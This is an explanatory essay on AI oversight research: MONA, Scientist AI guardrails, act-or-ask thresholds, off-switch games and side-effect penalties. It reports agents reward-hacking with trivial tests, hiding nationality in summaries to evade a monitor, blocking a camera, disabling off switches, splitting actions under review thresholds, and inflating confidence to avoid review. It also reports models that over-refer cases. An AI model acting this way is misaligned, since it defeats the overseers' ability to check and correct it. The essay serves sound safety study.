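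The safety case reports no experiments. It sets requirements for the method that would separate claims from facts, but does not supply an algorithm. One of LawZero's published experiments used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, dropout, is also a training technique, so a model might be able to detect when it is in training. This adds to the worry about current systems but does not test the proposed alternative. A more direct test would be to train an existing language model further on relabelled data with LawZero's objective, then compare its honesty and accuracy with the original's. The safety case suggests this as a source of evidence, although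 the Predictor itself would not start from an existing model.

### MONA: learning one step at a time

MONA is a less radical proposal, since it keeps reinforcement learning and changes how far into the future an action's consequences count toward its training reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) target multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it, and in the multi-step version it must combine at least two steps to do so. Such plans are hard to catch because an early step can look harmless while it undermines the evaluation of a later one.

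In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future rewards. An action can therefore earn credit for something that happens much later, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA drops the future rewards and replaces them with an overseer's approval. At each step, the agent learns to maximise

immediate reward + approval,

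where approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how useful the action will be later on. The optimisation is short-sighted, or myopic, and the approval supplies the foresight. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

The paper proves that when a MONA agent chooses an action, training gives it an incentive to influence the result of that step and the approval that step receives, but not later states or rewards. The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

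### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they were thorough, and this score counted a tenth as much as the share of tests that the program passed. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and that the program then passes 70% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares totals of 0.8 and 1.1, so it favours trivial tests. For the test-writing step, MONA compares only the scores for the tests themselves, which are both 0.1, so it does not favour trivial tests.

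After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with a list that was already sorted, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on a separate set of good tests. Its own tests were also more varied, probably because of habits from the model's earlier training, since MONA did not reward thoroughness either. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

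The second test was about hidden reasoning. An agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

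The ordinary agent scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its score fell sharply, which shows that nationality influenced its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

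The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. If so, a developer cannot prevent hidden reasoning just by not penalising what a model writes.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, used a four-by-four grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for more reward. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. In another run, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed the behaviour. This is some of the best evidence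 for MONA because it shows that the method can both prevent an agent from discovering a hack and remove one it already knows.

The researchers also tried an auction in which two agents could collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored collusion but settled on competitive bidding under both methods, so the result was inconclusive.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will generally earn less measured reward than an ordinary one. In these tests that was mostly an advantage, since much of the ordinary agent's extra reward came from cheating. But none of the three environments contained a strategy that was both surprising and good, so the tests provide little evidence about how often MONA would miss useful discoveries. AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players at first, and an overseer would probably not have approved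 it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would struggle to find such a move.

An agent trained with MONA can still improve on its overseer to some extent. The paper proves that if approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent performs at least as well as the expert. With perfect approval, it performs optimally. People can also often recognise a good plan that they could not have written. The DeepMind team preferred better monitoring for the systems of early 2025 and advised against using MONA for them. It developed the method for systems whose mistakes people can no longer reliably detect.

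The benefit depends heavily on where approval comes from. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers passed each summary to a separate, fixed model and based approval on whether that model's decision turned out to be right. The agent learned to influence the model through the tone of its summaries, and reward hacking returned. Approval has to reflect whether a step seems good beforehand, because the more it depends on what happens afterward, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

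Human judgement is expensive, so developers will want to automate it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up, tried this on the camera task. In DeepMind's released data, an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best resulting agent also never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

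The low success rate may be due to short training rather than the classifiers. This agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that cannot do the task also has few chances to cheat. The experiment therefore gives little evidence either way about automated approval, and a much longer run of the same code would be more informative.

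### Inside a larger agent

Suppose the joinery firm builds a loop that lists possible actions, uses the Predictor to estimate which is most likely to increase profits, and carries out that action. The whole system now has a goal even though the Predictor does not, and a more accurate Predictor would make the system better at pursuing it. This is Karnofsky's tool without the human step. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent. The system's safety would depend on the guardrail and on whether anyone had included the relevant harm in *H*.

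LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other developers' agents, to block actions it judges likely to cause harm. This is plausible because a guardrail with no goals has no reason to collude with the agent it checks. But the agent can look for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, an agent that tries 5,000 different harmful plans will get about five through. The theorem does not cover this case because it excludes hostile queries.

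Ordinary business decisions could also undermine consequence invariance. A company that sells agents will want to compare versions of the Predictor by how well the agents complete customers' tasks. If it keeps the version with the best results, it is selecting a Predictor for its effects, even though the training code has not changed. The paper forbids this, but the competitive pressure that led developers to turn advisers into agents would push them to do it.

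MONA trains agents, so its limit does not depend on keeping a system passive. However, it removes an incentive from only one stage of training. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's argument that a model could pursue reward hacks because of a character it acquired in some other way, even if reinforcement learning did not encourage them. Later ordinary training on outcomes would also restore the incentive, so a developer who buys a MONA-trained model and then trains it to maximise completed tasks should not expect the limit to survive.

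### When the overseer cannot judge a step

MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise a reward hack, though they must still be able to tell a useful step from a useless one. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps small enough to evaluate accurately, and smaller still if one step could do unacceptable damage. Such small steps could severely restrict a very capable agent. They may also fail to help, because a person can understand every line of a program without seeing what the whole program is for.

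Random errors by the overseer mainly make the agent less competent. When the researchers added noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task reliably, and optimising over too many led it to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate number of steps gave good performance without cheating. Systematic errors are more dangerous. An overseer who is impressed by confident explanations will train the agent to write them, and MONA offers no protection because the deception takes only one step. Experiments with weak overseers test how often such judgements fail.

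If the overseer consulted a better judge, such as a prediction market, the agent could still learn the hack. In the loan test, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it would score well, which would reward the agent for hiding the nationality there.

Scientist AI does not need a person to judge each answer, because the Predictor itself estimates the harm. If the evidence supports a dangerous interpretation of a question, the estimate should rise and the guardrail should withhold the answer. This works only if the data contain enough information to reveal the danger. If the fallback is to ask a person, that person will also receive many of the cases about which the Predictor was least certain. Some are easy to resolve, as when the joinery firm's owner checks a suspicious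 invoice with a phone call. But if neither the Predictor nor any person can evaluate a plan, the only cautious fallback is not to carry it out, and its developers would have to accept losing any good it might have done.

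## When to act and when to ask: the LookOut calculation

A system that can refer decisions to a person needs a rule for when to do so. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out an early one for LookOut, an assistant that scheduled meetings from email. As Horvitz explained in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), LookOut read each message that a user opened and used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The classifier first learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and kept learning from what the user did. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

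### Two thresholds

Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If the user wants the action with probability *p*, the expected utilities are:

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(do nothing) = *p* × u(do nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(do nothing, unwanted)

Let *B* be how much better it is to act than to do nothing if the user wants the action, and *L* how much worse it is if the user does not. The two options break even when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*L*, so the system should act if *p* is above

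*p*\* = *L* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose acting is worth 10 if the user wants it and −90 if not, and doing nothing is always worth 0. The break-even probability is then 90/100, or 0.9.

Asking is a third option. Suppose the time and distraction of answering a question are worth −2 to the user. Asking is then worth 10 − 2 = 8 if the user wants the action, and −2 if not.

| Option | If wanted | If unwanted | Expected utility |
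|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 8 | −2 | 10*p* − 2 |
| Act | 10 | −90 | 100*p* − 90 |

Asking is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking only if 100*p* − 90 exceeds 10*p* − 2, which requires *p* to be above 88/90, or about 0.978. A system that is 95% sure should therefore ask, or act if it has no way of asking.

If the penalty for an unwanted action is 9,990 instead of 90, the upper threshold rises to about 0.9998. The system may then act alone only if the chance that the action is unwanted is below 1 in 4,995, compared with 1 in 45 before. The lower threshold stays at 0.2 because it depends on the penalty for asking a question, not on the penalty for an unwanted action.

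The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, which lowers that threshold. If asking a question lowers utility more, the range in which asking is best shrinks, and in this example it disappears when the loss is 9. LookOut let users set either the utilities or the two thresholds.

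LookOut's mistakes did little harm because it left the appointment on the screen for the user to correct and save. The same calculation gives much stricter thresholds for an assistant that sends money.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

The LookOut calculation assumes that users know what they want and answer correctly. Someone who reviews an agent's actions can miss a harmful one. Let *q* be the chance that the action is harmful, *H* the loss if it is, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *c* the cost of a review. The expected loss is *qH* without review and *q*(1 − *d*)*H* + *c* with it, so review pays when

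*q* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose the joinery firm's owner spends £2 worth of time checking a payment, catches 80% of wrong payments, and would lose £1,000 on each one missed. Checking is worthwhile if more than one payment in 400 is wrong. If the owner is tired and catches only 20%, checking is worthwhile only if more than one in 100 is wrong. For a £40,000 payment, even the tired owner should check if more than one in 4,000 is wrong. Unlike LawZero's α, this rule has a separate term for severity.

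Review can be worthwhile and still leave too much risk. If a £40,000 payment has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is £2,000. A check by the tired owner takes £2 of effort and reduces that loss by £400, leaving £1,600. The owner should probably hold such a payment until somebody has confirmed it with the supplier.

The formula also leaves out harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. If the false-positive rate is *f* and a harmless action is worth *B*, review has a net benefit only if *qdH* exceeds *c* + (1 − *q*)*fB*.

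A harder problem is that the catch rate depends on how much else the reviewer has to check. Suppose the owner checks 20 unusual payments a month, each with a 5% chance of losing £1,000, and catches 80% of the bad ones. The checks prevent an expected £800 of losses and cost £40. The firm also makes 200 routine payments, each with a 0.5% chance of the same loss. At a catch rate of 80%, checking one of them prevents an expected £4 of losses and costs £2. But if the extra work lowers the owner's catch rate to 50% for all payments, the 220 checks prevent £1,000 of losses and cost £440. The net benefit falls from £760 to £560, even though each routine check still prevents more than it costs. A firm therefore has to set its threshold by considering the reviewer's whole workload, using catch rates measured at that workload, rather than one action at a time.

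### From rejecting cases to choosing who decides

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow had already derived a similar rule for pattern-recognition machines that may reject an item instead of classifying it. If a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of *c*, the machine should choose the most likely class only if that class has a probability above 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, a filter that sorts emails into genuine and fraudulent would label an email genuine if its probability of being genuine is above 0.8, label it fraudulent if that probability is below 0.2, and leave it unclassified in between.

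The filter doesn't need an exact probability to follow this rule, and accuracy matters most near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, regardless of who decides next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced this fixed penalty with one based on the errors that the next decision-maker would make. In their method, learning to defer, training minimises the model's losses on the cases it decides plus the person's losses on the cases it passes on. They proved that rejection under Chow's rule is equivalent to learning to defer when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

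The difference matters if the person and the model find the same cases hard. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so ordinary rejection would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, later developed a way to train a function that makes predictions together with one that chooses who decides. With enough data, their training objective leads to the best division of cases between the model and the expert.

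If only accuracy counts, learning to defer gives people fewer cases as models improve, and eventually it may give them none. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, where whoever is more likely to be right should make the final decision. An agent's greater accuracy is a weaker reason to remove a person who can veto its actions, because the veto adds a second check to the agent's judgement. The formula *qdH* > *c* does not require the reviewer to be better than the agent. A less accurate reviewer is still worth having if they catch some of the agent's serious mistakes with little effort and don't block too much useful work.

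### The off-switch game

An agent could also make this calculation itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is designed to maximise value for a human but is uncertain how much the human values an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off, an outcome worth 0.

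Suppose the action is again worth 10 with probability *p* and −90 otherwise. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 10*p*, because the bad action never happens. Acting at once is worth 100*p* − 90, so waiting gains 90(1 − *p*). This gain is 9 when *p* is 0.9, 0.9 when *p* is 0.99, and zero when the robot is certain the action is good. Waiting carries no penalty in this game, so the robot never does worse by waiting. If waiting reduced the payoff by 2, as a question did in the LookOut example, the robot should act without asking when *p* is above 0.978, the same threshold as in that example.

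Human mistakes weaken the reason to wait even if asking is free. Suppose the human wrongly blocks a good action, or wrongly allows a bad one, with probability *e*. The robot then does better to act at once if

*p* / (1 − *p*) > 9(1 − *e*) / *e*.

If the human errs 5% of the time, the robot should stop deferring when *p* exceeds about 0.994. At an error rate of 20%, the threshold falls to about 0.973. If the human decides by tossing a coin, the threshold is 0.9, the same as if there were no human to ask.

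Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a more general result for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from waiting is

Δ = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*),

where *r* is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the human's choices depend less on the action's value. The second grows if the human overrules the robot more often. In the paper's example, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

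Designers could keep an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the loss of value was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests that deference reduces an agent's usefulness more as its tasks become more complex.

Becoming certain is harmless if the agent is right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objected that the first version of an advanced system may contain errors, and people need to be able to correct it despite them. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the underlying framework, in which an AI learns what a person wants by interacting with them. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI that has wrongly become sure its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that the user is biased against admitting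 a love of vanilla.

The same essay shows that deference can fail when the game repeats. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. If the human orders a shutdown when the robot proposes the bad action, the robot does better by staying on and proposing the other one. Adding a "wait" reply, which rejects the action without ending the game, gives the robot a reason to obey shutdown orders again. The essay describes such failures as fairly mild, because these agents usually pause or ask again and are unlikely to carry out the rejected action.

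Private information is a more serious problem for capable agents. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that has code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which yields an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75.

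This assistant would be wrong to always defer to the user, even though it shares the user's goals and the user is perfectly rational. The user could safely make every decision if the assistant could pass on everything it had observed. Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI suggests that sharing this information will get harder, because a capable system may know more about a plan than it can explain.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extended the model to repeated decisions with costs. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and the person either trusts or oversees it. They proved that, under certain conditions on both sides' incentives, an agent that gains by acting more autonomously can't make the person worse off. They also trained two language models to play the agent and the human in realistic tool-use tasks, and safety violations fell. But the person can intervene only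 if the agent asks, so the guarantees depend on the designer getting the incentives right. A firm would be safer if its software also held risky payments whether or not the agent asked.

### How language models choose

Language models do not reliably follow any of these rules by default. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or refer it to a person. If a wrong action is four times as bad as a referral, Chow's rule applies with *c* = 1/4, and the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

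The researchers told each model how accurate a simple predictor was on similar cases, and estimated the accuracy at which the model would refer half of the cases to a human. This implicit threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two models it was above 100%, so they would refer most cases even if the prediction were certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones from the same family.

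Together, stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. After fine-tuning on worked calculations of expected cost, the small model Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, including on a type of decision absent from its training. When the prompt omitted the accuracy figure, the model made one up, which lowered its score to about 84%. The training taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be right.

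Other researchers have replaced the fixed threshold with the value of information, or how much an answer would improve the agent's next action. An assistant may be very unsure which of two invoices the owner would pay first, but if it can pay both today, the answer has no value. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that a fixed probability threshold is guaranteed to be optimal only under special conditions, such as when the benefit of acting rises with the probability and any drawbacks stay the same. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that calculating the value of each question matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

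*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar system called REVOIR. It lists what the user might mean, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR asked less, because a correction supplies the same information.

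Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked for very few clarifications at higher levels of reasoning effort, apparently because they spent the extra effort on their answers rather than on checking whether they had understood the request. This is some evidence that better reasoning may not produce better judgement about when to ask. However, the users were simulated, and the agents were answering questions, not taking dangerous actions.

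### When the probabilities are wrong

All of these rules need roughly calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. In the LookOut example, a system that reports 0.98 when the true probability is 0.9 will act and get 0 on average, when it could have got 7 by asking. If an unwanted action has a value of −9,990 and the system reports 0.9999 when the true probability is 0.99, it averages −90 each time it acts.

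These errors are common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition they tested. Errors can also cancel out in an average. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some content-moderation decisions. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks predicted success 77% of the time. Agents were best calibrated when told to look for bugs. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies agents that hand work to a stronger model. It proves a calibration-dependent bound on the extra cost and identifies confident mistakes as the main failure.

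*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. By the same reasoning, the joinery firm could set a stricter threshold for payments than for emails if its assistant is more overconfident about payments.

Calibrated risk estimates can still fail to show which actions need review. If 1% of payments are wrong and the assistant reports a 1% risk for every payment, it is perfectly calibrated, but the owner can't tell which ones to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about constant predictions in general. To apply a review threshold, the assistant also has to estimate the chance that a particular action is harmful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead has agents estimate at each step whether the whole task will eventually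 succeed, since many different steps can lead to success. A task can succeed even though one of its steps did damage, so this estimate can't replace an estimate of each action's risk.

### Rare disasters and irreversible losses

Calibration is hardest to check when mistakes would do the most harm. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 4,995 actions are unwanted, a firm would need about 15,000 similar cases with no unwanted actions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained and tested models with the cost of an error set at up to 50 times the cost of a referral, which corresponds to a threshold of 98%, so their results provide little evidence about disasters thousands or millions of times as costly.

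If a mistake would cost £1 million, a review costs £2 and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, review pays when the risk exceeds four in a million. Hardly anyone could tell whether the true risk is above or below that, so it is more practical to require review for every such action, whatever probability the system reports. Expected losses in pounds can also understate the danger, since a single loss of £100,000 might bankrupt a firm that could survive a hundred losses of £1,000 over several years. *H* should therefore measure the harm to the firm, which may grow much faster than the amount lost.

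Another drawback of irreversible actions is that they remove the chance to use information that arrives later. Suppose the assistant proposes deleting old customer records to save £10 in storage. There is a 5% chance that a dispute will make the records worth £150, so deleting them now is worth £2.50 more on average than keeping them for good (£10 minus 5% of £150). But if the firm will know within a month whether there is a dispute, it can pay £1 for another month's storage and then decide. There is a 95% chance that it will delete the records and save £9, so waiting is worth £8.55 more on average than keeping them for good. Economists call the extra £6.05 from waiting option value.

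Comparing only "delete" and "keep" would miss the value of waiting to learn more, and would favor deletion. The LookOut rule can include that value if "wait" is one of the options, but the system then has to predict what it might learn later. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it would miss much of the value in a long task. Its treatment of corrections does cover the opposite case, where mistakes are easy to fix and the agent can reasonably act first.

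### Estimates from the system under review

An agent that supplies its own probabilities partly controls whether anyone reviews its actions. If the joinery firm's assistant reports 0.98 instead of 0.9, the estimate crosses the threshold and the owner never sees the payment. Training that rewards completed tasks could favour high estimates, even without deception, because they lead to fewer interruptions. The assistant could also understate *H*, for example by describing a new supplier as an existing one. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game* (2026) models part of this problem with an AI that knows how good its proposal is and a human who does not.

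The firm can reduce the problem by taking the estimates from elsewhere. Its software can set *H* from the amount and recipient in the bank's records, and a separate model can estimate *q*. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), for example, uses a simple model to predict success from the full record of an agent's actions. That record can still be misleading if the agent wrote most of it.

The owner can also check a random sample of payments that did not trigger a review and compare the results with the assistant's estimates. Over a few months, this would probably expose an assistant that is always too confident, but probably not one that is accurate about ordinary payments and badly wrong about one large payment a year.

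## Measuring an action's impact: side-effect penalties and undo

The LookOut rule requires an estimate of the harm that an unwanted action would do, but designers cannot list every possible harm in advance. A robot that carries boxes across a workshop might break a vase or knock somebody over, and a reward for delivering boxes would not penalize either. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried to use a general penalty for side effects instead of listing harms. Later, less ambitious work on language-model agents mostly classifies actions by whether someone can undo them, and holds some back until somebody has checked them.

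### Penalties for closing off options

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the agent had moved the world from a baseline, such as the starting state. A penalty is more flexible than a ban because it can let the agent break eggs to make an omelette, but should still deter it from walking through a vase to save a few steps.

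The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. This gives every irreversible change the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states the agent has cut off. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, from 1 if it is already there to 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average, over all states *s*, of

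max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0).

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. Designers give the agent *n* auxiliary goals, which can be random and have nothing to do with its task. In the version from 2020, the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

(*λ*/*n*) × Σ |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, do nothing)|,

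where *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> is how well the agent could do on goal *i* if it took that action and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that damage usually gets in the way of many goals at once, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced the standard test, a small board on which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. If the agent takes the shortest path, it pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out, because it can push but not pull. If it takes a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right and can still move it back. The agent's reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but a hidden score deducts 10 points if the box is left in a corner.

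Suppose there are four auxiliary goals, each of which rewards having the box on a particular square.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push into corner | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the corner | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Box on square A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Box on square B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Box on square C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average change from doing nothing | | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Suppose the task is worth 1 by the short path and 0.9 by the long one, and count only the penalty for the push. If *λ* is 1, the short path scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the long one 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent takes the long path. If *λ* is 0.1, the scores are 0.94 and 0.89, so the agent takes the short path and pushes the box into the corner. The agent avoids this only if *λ* is above 0.2, so someone still has to choose a suitable *λ*, even though no one has to write a rule about boxes.

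### Gridworld and SafeLife results

Krakovna and colleagues scored agents on the box task, giving 0 for pushing the box into the corner and 1 for taking the safe path. Agents with either relative reachability or the attainable-utility penalty scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0, as did an agent penalized only for being unable to return to the baseline. Even the safe path leaves the agent on the other side of the box and unable to return to the baseline, so this penalty was the same for both paths.

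*Conservative Agency* compared the methods on five gridworlds, including one with a person in the way and one with an off switch. Attainable utility preservation got the best outcome in all five, relative reachability in three, and an ordinary agent in two. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the box. Turner and colleagues attributed their method's advantage mainly to its baseline and to penalising gains as well as losses, and expected relative reachability to do equally well with the same choices.

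These boards had at most dozens of states, but SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions. Its cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for creating grey cells or removing red ones. They separately measured damage to green cells, which the reward ignored. They used a single auxiliary goal, generated by a neural network that had learned to compress images of the game.

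The penalty reduced damage in all four tasks, but by very different amounts. In the easiest building task, the agent did 28% as much damage as the same kind of agent without a penalty, and earned more reward. When new cells appeared at random, it did 39% as much damage and earned 111% of the reward. With more green cells on the board, it did 63% as much damage but earned less reward. In the task of removing red cells, it did about three quarters as much damage.

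An agent with a cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, did less damage in two of the tasks but usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random. With the attainable-utility method, using more auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the small gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight goals worked worse than one, and the researchers could not explain why. When they raised *λ* far enough, the agent stopped moving.

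### Compared with what?

How an agent with a side-effect penalty behaves depends heavily on the baseline. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, eating the sushi counted as a change, so agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt to prevent it. An office assistant with this baseline would have a reason to stop employees from deleting their own old emails.

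An alternative baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In another test, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With this baseline, many agents collected the reward and then put the vase back. The vase would have broken without them, so they received a penalty for every step it stayed intact.

The version that avoided both problems compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward. But putting a vase *on* the belt does no visible damage until later, so the agent also has to predict the later effects of each action. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a driving agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled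 anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but designers need to know about driving to choose it, and the aim was to avoid such task-specific rules.

Deciding whether to penalise only lost options or every change is similarly difficult. An agent penalised only for losing options can disable its own off switch, because staying on preserves its options. Penalising gains as well can prevent this, but also discourages improvements that people want.

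### Harm from many small steps

An agent can't avoid the step-by-step penalty just by splitting a large change into small ones. If nothing else in the world is changing, the penalties for the separate steps add up to roughly the total change, or more. But splitting does work if the designer exempts small effects. For example, if the designer ignores any average change below 0.05, an agent can take 20 steps of 0.03 and do as much damage as pushing the box into the corner, without any penalty. LawZero's guardrail needed a second threshold for the same reason.

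A review threshold also exempts small effects from review, even when they add up to a large one. If the joinery firm lets its assistant pay known suppliers up to £500 without approval, the assistant can make 30 payments of £450, totalling £13,500, without anyone looking at them. A cap on the running total solves this easily. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nested limits such as sandboxes, rate limits and budget caps for actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". A cap works less well if the steps are of different kinds, because there is no single quantity to add up.

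### Why the penalties did not carry over

Calculating attainable utility for an email assistant would mean estimating how every possible email affects the assistant's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid this by replacing the goals with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller language models. Their method penalizes an action if its scores differ from those of a safe default, such as deferring to a person. Their software also adjusts *λ* after each outcome, so nobody has to guess its value. This controls the long-run rate of bad outcomes, but they acknowledge that it is less suited to extremely rare disasters.

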